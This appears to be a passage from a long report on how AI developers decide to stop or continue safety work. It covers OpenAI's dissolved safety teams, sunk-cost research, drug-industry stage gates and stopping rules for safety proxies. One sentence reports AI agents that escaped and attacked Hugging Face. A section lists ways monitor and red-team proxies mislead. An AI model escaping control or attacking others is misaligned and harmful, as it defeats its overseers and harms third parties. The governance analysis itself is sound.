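Ending the routine runs looks reasonable. The check had found nothing new, it took effort that could go elsewhere, and Anthropic repeated it at least once after the routine runs ended. An occasional repeat takes much less effort than a permanent process and would give the company a chance to notice if its training data got worse. Anthropic would also have to remember why it stopped, because that reason would no longer hold if it later cut the reviews that made the check redundant.

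Retiring the whole goal is harder to justify on this evidence, because the goal also covered other work, such as the tests on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment and reports the results, but alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal of its own. The company says it is considering which goals would be most effective and will publish more about its thinking.

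### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's changes have mostly concerned teams. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to ensure the safety of AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

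According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. If so, OpenAI had cut the team's resources well before closing it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk over time, because the pledge covered only the computing power secured by 2023. If the company's total had grown tenfold, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2%.

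AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for highly capable AI, closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready. According to his farewell message, the economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist and the other staff joined various teams. He arranged for some of the projects to go to a new team, Mission Alignment.

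The Mission Alignment team didn't last long either. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. By August 2026 Achiam had left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Any project that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment therefore lost its team twice in less than two years.

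The latest case is in dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Other outlets repeated the claim, but OpenAI denied it. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

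| Team | What happened | Where the people and work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 | Both leaders left OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | Dissolved in October 2024 | Economic research to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment, other staff to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | Dissolved in 2026 | Seven employees to other teams; its leader became chief futurist, then left |
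| Preparedness | Reportedly dissolved in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks; its former head now studies self-improving AI |

Both sides agree on much of what happened to Preparedness. OpenAI has separate leaders for its three main areas of risk, and says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. This arrangement may not be very new, since a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that OpenAI's preparedness work was already spread across several teams. Whether this counts as disbanding a team depends partly on how the term is defined, and matters less than who sets these people's priorities.

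OpenAI reportedly described the changes as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. That explains why a company might want fewer teams in general, but not why this team should have been cut, and it doesn't show whether the new arrangement would reduce risk more effectively.

### Separate teams or embedded staff?

The argument for spreading safety staff through the company is that they then work beside the people who build the models. As The Next Web points out, colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team instead of acting on them, and the team's members may know less about a system than the engineers do. Someone who works on cyber risk with the engineers every day can also suggest a change before the design is final.

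A separate team has the advantage of seeing all the risks together. If each risk has its own leader and nobody compares returns across risks, safeguards that help with several of them will tend to be neglected, as in the earlier three-risk example. Embedded staff may also find it harder to delay a product when their managers' success depends on its release.

A separate team also makes it easier to hold a company to account. OpenAI had promised a named team, Superalignment, a specific amount of computing power, so journalists could report that the team hadn't received it. If OpenAI had spread the same researchers through the company without a target, it could have given them just as little, and outsiders would have had nothing to compare it with. But the pledge also shows that a separate team isn't guaranteed resources.

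Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decides what to do when a model reaches a critical threshold. The Next Web overstates the Preparedness team's role when it argues that a named team used to be responsible for this decision. A change to the team mainly affects who gathers the evidence for the decision.

OpenAI's recent record doesn't favour either arrangement. The company could still act on a warning after the reported break-up, since it slowed work on Astra in August. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped before the reported break-up, when the Preparedness team still had its own head. Some leaders didn't know about warning signs that staff had noticed weeks earlier. Neither a central team nor well-placed staff can help much if they don't share information with each other.

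A company can also combine the two. DeepMind has a dedicated safety team that keeps its own research agenda and has also helped to put probes into Gemini. OpenAI says that specialists in each area now report to a single head of safety, and this structure could work similarly. That depends on whether Jain can move people between areas and whether product managers can overrule her. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either.

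High turnover may do more damage than either structure. OpenAI reassigned the Preparedness team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to healthcare work the following spring, and Scandinaro led the team for only about five months. OpenAI's previous head of safety and its head of ethics also left in the summer of 2026. Each new leader has to learn what earlier ones promised and which projects they left unfinished. One former employee told Obsolete that even insiders couldn't tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

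The three areas that OpenAI named in August match the Tracked Categories in its Preparedness Framework. It did not name a leader for the Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, so outsiders don't know who is responsible for those risks under the new structure. It may be the alignment teams, but Axios, citing Wired, reported that those teams were also in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

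## Does effort already spent distort these decisions?

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then lowered their priority in March 2025. The time already spent was a sunk cost, so it shouldn't have affected the decision. But people often put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. A developer that does this will keep people working on one risk when they could prevent more harm elsewhere. A developer could also make the opposite mistake and stop useful work too soon.

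### The founding experiments

In the best-known field test, reported in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), Ohio University's theatre charged its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, the normal price, or a discounted $13 or $8, in random order. The buyers had all asked for a ticket before they heard about any discount, so the three groups should have been equally keen on plays.

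Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

This is weak evidence. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples, which left fewer than 20 people in each group, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. People who got a $7 discount behaved almost exactly like people who got a $2 discount, although they had paid $5 less.

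A questionnaire produced a much larger difference. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that was developing a plane ordinary radar couldn't detect. The company had spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete when a rival started selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research money to finish. Of another 60 students asked whether they would spend $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, only 10 said yes.

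Part of this gap may be reasonable, because $1 million buys more when most of the work is done. Arkes and Blumer tried to address this by asking another group about spending $10 million from scratch, and again 10 out of 60 said yes. But they never asked about a company that had inherited a nearly finished plane for nothing and could complete it for $1 million. If students wanted to finish that plane too, the reason would be the low remaining cost, since the company would have no past spending to consider.

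Another of their questions has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a choice of the two trips in a radio contest, 44 out of 86 chose the $100 trip. This second group imagined paying nothing, so perhaps many of them took the price as a sign of quality.

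In an earlier experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play the part of someone making an investment decision for a company. He varied whether the student was personally responsible for a previous decision and whether that decision had turned out well. According to Arkes and Blumer's summary, students who felt responsible for a failure went on to invest more in it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded.

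Researchers have had trouble replicating Staw's experiment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Responsibility may well matter, but Staw's experiment alone is not a good basis for predicting how a research manager will behave.

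### How large is the effect?

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 comparisons between people with high sunk costs and people with low or no sunk costs. The average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.63. They separated two kinds of decision:

- In a utilisation decision, someone has paid for a thing and chooses whether to use it, as with the theatre tickets. The average effect was 0.58.
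- In a progress decision, someone chooses whether to put more into an unfinished project, as with the plane. The average effect was 0.44.

The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant. Decisions about safety projects are progress decisions. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen person with high sunk costs would be more willing to continue than a randomly chosen person without them about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sunk costs had no effect. So sunk costs shift people's decisions noticeably, but many other things matter too.

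The effect also varies a lot around these averages. Sunk costs affected students and other young people, who make up many of the samples, more than they affected older adults. In utilisation decisions, the effect faded with time after the payment. Familiarity with economics made no clear difference to those decisions, which fits an earlier result from Arkes and Blumer. They gave the ski question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and about a third chose the expensive trip, the same as among students who had never taken economics.

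Some experiments found no effect. Roth and colleagues describe one in which researchers sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, and people who had paid more didn't use it more. In another, players of a computer game sailed to islands and dug for treasure. Most of them ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that a larger initial investment made participants *less* likely to continue when their choices had real financial consequences. They found the usual bias when they used hypothetical scenarios. This raises doubts about the older studies, since the plane and Staw's company were both imaginary. However, participants in an experiment stand to lose only money. A manager who stops a project may also lose a team, a reputation and several years of specialised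 skill, and these losses could make the manager more likely to continue.

### Why people keep going

Sunk costs are only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews the causes that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. Four of the main explanations lead to different predictions.

The first explanation is self-justification. Someone who stops a project has to admit that starting it was a mistake, and investing more postpones that admission. Arkes and Blumer favoured a related explanation, that people don't want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine they had two identical ready meals, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and had to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would have eaten the $5 meal and only 2 the $3 meal. The students had no failing project to defend, so a dislike of waste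 seems to have some influence of its own.

The second explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of x feels as bad as the square root of x. A manager who has already lost 9 units feels a pain of 3. Losing another 7 raises the total to 16 and the pain to 4, an increase of only 1. A manager who starts from zero would feel a pain of about 2.6 from the same loss. The first manager therefore finds it easier to risk more money for a chance of getting everything back.

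Loss aversion can make people persist only if they add the new loss to the old one. If they consider each decision separately, it can make them quit. Negrini and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for their reverse effect, so loss aversion alone can't predict which mistake a manager will make.

Some people continue a project because they want to finish it, not because of what they have already spent. In most projects, money spent and work completed rise together, so their effects are easy to confuse. Roth and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent went up. That could be because they had spent so much or because the project was nearly done.

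Finally, managers may continue a failing project to protect their reputations. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut modelled this in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989). In their model, a manager always switches if everyone can see the evidence against the project, but if only the manager can see it, switching would reveal that the original choice was poor. A manager who cares about reputation may therefore carry on with a project that ought to end, even while understanding that sunk costs are irrelevant.

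| Explanation | When the pull to continue should weaken |
|---|---|
| Self-justification | Someone else takes over the decision |
| Diminishing pain from losses | Past losses were small, or the manager treats them as closed |
| Wanting to finish | Much of the work remains, whatever the company has spent |
| Protecting a reputation | Others can see the same evidence as the manager |

Bank lending provides some support for the first explanation. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that changing the person responsible for a loan and monitoring it more closely both reduced escalation. But monitoring also led some lenders to avoid rating a borrower as riskier, because a worse rating would have made the bank intervene. Anthropic's staff had a similar incentive under its old policy, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause.

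### Chief executives and their acquisitions

Sunk costs are hard to study in real companies because managers usually spend more on projects they believe in. If they later stick with the expensive ones, the cause could be the belief or the spending. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) presents a way to separate these two causes.

When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares. If the stock market rises between signing and completion, the buyer pays more in dollars for the same business. The rise is unrelated to how good the purchase was. Guenzel's 2020 draft covers 558 such acquisitions in the United States, with a median cost of $99 million.

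Buyers whose costs had risen by chance were slower to sell the business later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cost change cut the rate of sales by 8–9%, for example from 100 to about 91 or 92 per 1,000 comparable buyers in a given year. Market movements after the purchase was completed, which could not affect the price paid, did not predict sales.

Guenzel rejects the reputation explanation here because a general rise in the market has nothing to do with a chief executive's skill. The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the purchase left, which suggests personal attachment, but at least half of it remained. The delays also seem to have been expensive. The average buyer's shares returned 3.8% less than expected between when it would have sold without the cost increase and when it did sell.

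This is the cleanest evidence that sunk costs affect large decisions by experienced people. The effect is modest, much smaller than the gap between 41 out of 48 and 10 out of 60 in the plane scenario.

### Small drug companies with one candidate

Drug development resembles safety research more closely than buying companies does, because a firm must decide after each stage whether uncertain results justify a more expensive next stage. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group, Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials may involve thousands of patients.

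They compared mature companies, which had many drugs on sale or in development, with small ones that usually had only one or two candidates.

| | Mature companies | Small companies with little cash | Small companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, reached Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

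The small companies pushed more candidates into Phase II, and those candidates did worse. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% for mature companies. American regulators eventually approved 8.5% of the small companies' candidates that had moved quickly to Phase II, compared with 28.6% of the mature companies'. Small companies with plenty of cash had the worst record, perhaps because they didn't have to convince new investors before continuing.

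Guedj and Scharfstein don't blame past spending. In their model, a company should go on to the next phase if

pX − I ≥ A,

where p is the chance of success, X is the payoff from success, I is the cost of the phase and A is what the drug is worth if development stops now. The manager of a one-drug company continues if pX − I + b ≥ A, where b is the manager's personal benefit from keeping the project alive. Managers who stop may lose their jobs, or find that their specialised skills have lost much of their value. Those at a mature company can move to another drug.

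This explanation is probably incomplete. If small companies had merely applied a lower standard to equally good drugs, at least as large a share of their candidates should have reached Phase III as at the mature companies, because any candidate that met the higher standard would also have met the lower one. But only 8 of 96 did (8%), compared with 22 of 139 (16%) at the mature companies. The small companies may have started with weaker drugs, or may have lacked the money for Phase III trials, which cost $86 million on average. But lack of money wouldn't explain the poor tumour results.

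Whatever the mix of causes, the pattern suggests that people's decisions depend partly on what they can do next. A safety team whose skills and standing depend on one method is in a similar position to a one-drug company, even if the team belongs to a large developer with many other projects.

### When continuing is rational

Continuing an expensive project isn't necessarily a fallacy. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is rational in many situations to let past spending influence a decision, because of the information it carries, its effect on reputation, and limits on money and time. Past work can also leave behind skills and tools that make the project cheaper to finish.

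Arkes and Blumer retell a story in which Thomas Edison understood this last point. In the 1880s his lamp factory was running below capacity. What he had already spent on the factory was irrelevant, but having it meant he could make 25% more lamps for only 2% more in costs. His associates thought this was a very poor idea, but he sold the extra lamps in Europe for far more than they added to his costs.

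The three-risk example shows how this applies to safety work. After the disappointing experiment, the third team would prevent 4.4 units of harm by working on risk B or 8.1 by working on risk A. The table shows how much harm the team would prevent over the next year, assuming that these figures are for a year's work, that the benefit from B arrives only when the team completes a monitoring tool, and that the benefit from A is proportional to the time spent.

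| State of the tool for B | Finish B, then spend any time left on A | Move to A now |
|---|---|---|
| Not started, 12 months needed | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Nine months spent, three needed | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Nine months spent on a design that doesn't work, 12 needed | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The team has spent nine months on the tool in both the second and third cases, but it should finish in the second and leave in the third. It should finish if the tool needs less than about six and a half more months, because 4.4 is 54% of 8.1 and 54% of a year is about six and a half months. A manager who thinks "we can't waste nine months" gets the second case right by luck and the third wrong. A manager who ignores sunk costs but also forgets to ask how much work is left abandons a nearly finished tool.

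Past effort can also help a team estimate its chance of success, and the same run of failures can support either continuing or stopping. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its problem has a solution, and it has worked for three quarters without finding one.

If the team is searching a list of four equally likely designs, one per quarter, and the first three have failed, only one is left. The chance that any solution exists has fallen from 50% to 20%. But a solution would have to be the last design, so the next quarter has a 20% chance of success, up from 12.5% for the first. The team has a better reason to work another quarter than it did at the start, even though the problem is less likely to have a solution.

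If each quarter is instead a fresh attempt with a 25% chance of solving a soluble problem, the three failures lower the chance of success in the next quarter from 12.5% to about 7%, which weakens the case for continuing. To know which situation it is in, the team has to identify what its past work has ruled out.

Reputation can be a good or a bad reason to continue. A manager who hides evidence to look competent is protecting himself at the company's expense. But if a company drops its public goals whenever something slightly better comes along, people will stop relying on its promises. Anthropic risked losing trust in this way when it dropped its promise to pause, and a comparison of marginal returns would leave out that risk.

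Limits on money and time matter because they may have ruled out the alternatives. With two months until a release, a team may have time to finish a mediocre safeguard but not to build a better one.

According to IESE Insight, a business school's research magazine, one recent account holds that people with incomplete preferences, who can't rank some of their options, can rationally stick to an earlier choice for the sake of consistency and stability. A developer that can't rank biological misuse against loss of control might therefore do better to keep its current division of effort than to reverse it every few months. This reason to continue applies only while the comparison remains unclear.

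### What carries over to AI developers

This evidence comes from students, lenders, chief executives and drug companies. The idea that safety teams at AI developers behave the same way is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to expect both similarities and differences.

Safety research has several features that make escalation likely. Results are often ambiguous, so a committed researcher can nearly always find a reason for one more experiment. Staff know much more than outsiders about how a project is going, and Kanodia and his colleagues expect managers to hide bad news in that situation. Many researchers have also built their careers on a single method.

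On the other hand, a frontier developer has many other projects, so it resembles a mature drug company more than a small one. DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave their work on sparse autoencoders lower priority, so self-justification didn't prevent them from changing course. They had other useful work to do, so their personal benefit from continuing (Guedj and Scharfstein's b) may have been small. They may have delayed practical tests because of mild escalation, or because they didn't realise how informative the tests would be.

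Anthropic kept its extreme-security project despite its own doubts. Its stated reason was what it would learn from the next phase, not what it had already spent, though the decision could look like a refusal to give up.

High turnover among leaders, as in OpenAI's preparedness work, should reduce self-justification, since a new leader has no old decisions to defend. But a leader with no attachment to a project may also not understand why it was worth starting.

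### Stopping too early

A drug company collects the revenue if its drug succeeds, but most of the benefit from a safeguard against catastrophe goes to people outside the AI developer. To adapt the drug model to this case, suppose the next stage of a safety project costs $8 million and has a 50% chance of preventing $40 million of expected harm, and that stopping would yield only the money saved. The stage prevents $20 million of harm on average, well above its cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, it gains an average of $2 million by spending $8 million. It will stop unless the person deciding has other reasons to value the project by at least $6 million more.

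Attachment to a project could supply that extra value, so the two biases might partly cancel. This is unreliable, though, because the people most attached to a safety project are usually the researchers, while senior managers control its resources. Attachment also favours old projects over new ones, whether or not the old ones are better.

A separate problem is that a safeguard's success is hard to see. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster is about 95% with the safeguard and 90% without it. A manager who started out 50% sure that the safeguard worked should be only 51% sure after five disaster-free years. But its costs appear in every budget. A manager looking for savings can cite the absence of disasters as evidence that the company doesn't need the safeguard, and the team has almost no evidence to offer in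 reply.

Both errors can also happen in the same company at once. Researchers may stick with a favourite method too long, taking effort from better safety work, while executives put too little effort into safety as a whole. Stopping work on the favourite method helps only if the researchers move to something more useful. If they move to product work instead, ending even a mediocre safety project could increase the total harm.

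OpenAI's dissolved teams do not prove that safety work ends too easily. Some of their work moved elsewhere, and the public record is skewed because journalists report when a company closes a team but rarely hear about a project that has continued for a year longer than it should have.

### Which observations would tell the errors apart?

A single decision is seldom enough to tell which error a company is making, but the error can show up in the outcomes of many projects, especially those the company nearly stopped or nearly kept.

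If a company continues projects because of the effort it has already spent, we would expect the least promising ones to rarely succeed. The cash-rich drug companies seem to fit this pattern, with only one of 31 candidates going on from Phase II to Phase III. But the right success rate depends on what a success is worth. If a success would prevent ten times as much harm as the same effort could prevent elsewhere, the least promising project that the company continues should have about a 10% chance of succeeding. The company is holding on too long if such projects succeed 3% of the time, and giving up too soon if it drops projects with a 20% chance.

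It is harder to learn what dropped projects would have achieved, but sometimes another organisation takes them up. *Dusting Off the Old Ones* (Hammoudeh, Krieger and Xu, 2022) identifies drug projects that large companies have shelved and tracks the progress of those that small companies license. Frequent success would suggest that the large companies had stopped too early, though the small companies presumably choose the most promising projects. A similar test is possible for sparse autoencoders, because DeepMind released a new set that other groups can use. If those groups use them to find dangerous behaviour that simpler methods miss, the case for DeepMind's decision will look weaker.

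A third test is whether past spending predicts which projects continue when their remaining costs and expected benefits are the same. Guenzel could test this because stock market movements had randomly changed the price of acquisitions. An AI developer might get a similar opportunity if an outage forced some projects, but not others, to repeat expensive computing runs. If managers were then more reluctant to end the affected projects, even though those projects were no closer to completion, that would be good evidence of escalation.

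The timing of closures can also help show whether a company stops projects too late or too early. If a new manager ends several projects soon after arriving, without any new results, the previous manager may have kept them going too long. A company that tends to close safety projects just before product launches or during budget cuts is more likely to be stopping too early, since neither event changes how much harm the work would prevent. A company that often has to rebuild teams or tools it recently gave up has probably also been stopping too early, because it underestimated what it would lose.

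## Which procedures help an organisation stop, defer or continue for good reasons?

A company can continue a project too long or drop it too soon, so a procedure that makes stopping easier isn't necessarily an improvement. Companies commonly use stopping rules, separate decision makers, staged funding and small trials. Nearly all the evidence on how well these work comes from other industries, so it supports only tentative conclusions about AI developers.

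### Setting a rule and changing the judge

A *stopping rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which a company will end or review a project. For example, a team building a misuse detector might agree in January to move to other work if the detector can't catch 60% of test attacks by June. The team would then be setting the threshold before it had six months of work to defend. Without a rule, the team could easily argue that the detector was promising if it caught 52% in June.

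In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to stop a failing new product. The executives had a strong bias towards continuing, and the researchers tried five ways of reducing it. Neither giving them better information nor having them commit at launch to a rule of their own made much difference. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked marginally better still, but no method removed the bias completely.

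Executives may write lenient rules for themselves or reinterpret them later, so an AI developer could have someone outside the team set the rules. Evidence from companies also supports changing the decision maker. In Guenzel's study of acquisitions, sunk costs had less effect after the chief executive who made the purchase left.

The new decision maker should also have no stake in closing the project. A head of product who wants a safety team's engineers is independent of the team but would gain from closing its project. The new decision maker also knows less about the work, so the team should still present the evidence.

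A rule has to allow for chance. If the detector really catches 60% of attacks, it will score below 60% nearly half the time in a test with 100 attacks, and it could easily score anywhere from 50% to 70%. With 1,000 attacks, the range narrows to about 57% to 63%. A better rule for the smaller test would be to stop below 50%, continue above 70% and ask an independent reviewer to decide when the score falls in between.

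Companies can also set a rule for when a project has succeeded. Anthropic decided in advance that it would meet its automated red-teaming goal if the system's findings were more substantial overall than those from its bug bounty, and it closed the goal on that basis in October 2026. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty. But Anthropic still had to decide for itself what counted as more substantial.

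### Staged funding and small trials

Under staged funding, a company pays for a project only up to the next review, or gate, where managers decide whether to fund another stage. This limits the loss from a bad project if managers are willing to stop it.

*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) describes how projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson often kept going despite a system of review gates. Early on, there was too much uncertainty for anyone to disprove a project's business case. Better information became available later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing and tended not to update the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project attracted more attention within the company, which seemed to make it harder to stop.

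The study covers one company, but it suggests that each gate needs a question people can answer by the time they reach it. After three months, for example, people may be able to tell whether a line of interpretability research beats a simple method on a useful task, but nobody could yet tell whether it will make advanced AI safe.

A small trial can show whether a project is likely to work before the company commits to all of it. In an invented example, a safety project needs 12 team-months and has a 20% chance of preventing 60 units of harm. The same team could prevent one unit a month doing other work. Both options prevent 12 units on average, so the company has no reason to prefer either. It could instead spend the first two months of the project on a trial, then continue only if the result is good.

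| Trial | Average harm prevented in 12 team-months |
|---|---|
| No trial | 12.0 |
| Always identifies whether the project will work | 20.0 |
| Passes 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones | 17.4 |
| No better than tossing a coin | 11.0 |

The third figure combines two outcomes. The project has an 18% chance of being good and passing the trial, which contributes 10.8 units. It has a 66% chance of failing the trial, which leaves ten months of other work and contributes 6.6 units.

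A fairly good trial is worth much more than it costs, but a useless one does harm. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about the tests that drug companies use to choose candidate drugs. If a test's scores correlate poorly with how useful the drugs prove to be in people (a correlation they call "predictive validity"), running the test on more candidates won't help much.

### AstraZeneca's reform

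The drug company AstraZeneca changed several of these procedures at once and published its success rates from before and after the changes. Its starting position was poor, according to BioPharma Dive.

| Success rate, 2005–2010 | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% |

AstraZeneca let more drug candidates through Phase I than its rivals did, then lost more of them in Phase II. In a review described in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014), the company's own staff blamed the way it judged its teams. Teams were judged favourably if they had many compounds in testing, so they had a reason to advance any compound that met the minimum standard. One project had seven back-up molecules, and all seven failed because of the same safety finding.

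In Pharm Exec's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*, an interview from about 2007, AstraZeneca's head of development said he had made teams write down the case for each late-stage drug and its risks, and had worked to give every project a key decision point. But the company also expected its researchers to supply about 24 molecules a year, up from nine or ten in 2001. Reviews are unlikely to stop many weak projects if people are under pressure to get more projects through them.

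From about 2011, AstraZeneca based its decisions about drug projects on five questions, known as the "5R framework". Staff had to ask whether they had the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. Teams also had to explain how they expected a drug to affect the disease, and the company kept fewer projects going. In pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*, Mene Pangalos, who led the change, described it as a move from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking" behaviour.

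The share of candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) puts the industry average at 6%. But it also reports that the number of molecules under study had fallen sharply while the number entering Phase III had stayed the same.

Part of the rise could therefore come from making fewer attempts. Pangalos said that about half of the molecules had been back-ups. Suppose four of a company's 100 candidates succeed, and 50 of the failures are back-ups. Dropping the back-ups raises the success rate from 4% to 8% without producing another drug. The company hasn't become better at finding drugs, but it still benefits because it can use the freed staff and money for something else.

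It is also hard to know how much the five questions contributed. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) lists changes to target validation, biomarkers, patient selection and safety assessment, and notes that AstraZeneca's analysis can't isolate the effect of animal testing. The effect of the framework as a whole is also hard to isolate. A new chief executive arrived in 2012 and cut research further, and the company dropped some disease areas to concentrate on its strongest, as Clinical Leader (2013) reported. AstraZeneca had also started from unusually bad years, so its results might have improved somewhat anyway.

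Timing further weakens the comparison. Developing a drug typically took eight years or more, so few of the drugs that finished Phase III by 2016 can have gone through the new process from the start. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, so they provide little evidence about more novel research. AstraZeneca could have learned more by introducing the framework in a randomly chosen half of its research groups and comparing them with the rest.

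AstraZeneca's ovarian cancer drug olaparib also shows the danger of stopping too early. The company halted development at the end of 2011 after disappointing Phase II results and took a $285 million charge. Its staff kept studying the data and found that the drug worked much better in patients with BRCA mutations, who made up about half of those in the trial. The company resumed development in 2013 (PMLiVE, *AZ’s olaparib enters phase III for ovarian cancer*), and American regulators approved the drug in December 2014 (Pink Sheet, 2014).

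The company could correct its mistake because it had kept the data and people were still examining it. A safety method can also disappoint in general but work well for a particular purpose, as sparse autoencoders may do for discovering unfamiliar concepts. A developer that stops work on a method should keep the tools and results that would let someone return to it.

### When success leaves no trace

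A stopping rule for safety work has to use proxies, measurements that stand in for the harm itself, because a developer may never know that a safeguard prevented a biological attack. A drug trial, by contrast, ends with a measured result, such as how long patients live.

| Proxy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Number of flaws a red team finds | The team may be too weak to find the rest |
| Share of planted attacks a monitor catches | Real attackers may use methods that nobody planted |
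| Time from an alert to a shutdown | Staff may react faster in a drill they expect |
| Effort needed to defeat a safeguard | Attackers with better AI tools may need far less |

These proxies provide evidence much faster than waiting for disasters. A company can plant 200 attacks in a week and see whether its monitor catches half of them or nearly all. It still has to judge how closely the planted attacks resemble real ones, which is the problem of predictive validity again. A drug company can eventually compare its early tests with results in patients, but a safety team may have no real-world outcome to compare its proxies with.

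Some proxies are especially easy to misread. Suppose a company plans to end a security project once its red team has found no new flaws for six months. It could meet that condition by improving its defences or by using a worse red team. Planting flaws first would help to distinguish the two. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, a team that finds 90% of the planted flaws would probably find even a single real one. A team that finds only 20% would miss all three of three real flaws about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), assuming it finds each independently.

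Safety results also go out of date faster than drug results. A drug that shrinks a certain kind of tumour this year should still do so next year, but attackers may find a way around a filter, and a new model may have abilities that the old tests didn't cover. When a company ends safety work because a proxy looks good, it should set a date for measuring again.

### What a written reason should contain

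When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, its Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification that includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and a serious incident can lead to an earlier update. These rules don't cover decisions to end safety work, but a company could adapt them for that purpose.

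Suppose a developer wants to stop having two people read random conversations about biology that its automatic filter has allowed. A sound written reason might contain the following:

- The evidence for stopping: in six months the reviewers read 4,000 conversations and found nothing harmful. They also caught 45 of 50 harmful conversations that the company had planted as a test.
- The residual risk: by the rule of three, up to about 0.08% of the allowed conversations could still be harmful. If there are a million a month, that is about 830.
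- The person taking over: a named engineer on the filter team will investigate any reports of harmful conversations.
- The new use of the effort: the two reviewers will test attacks split across several conversations, of which the filter catches only 30%.
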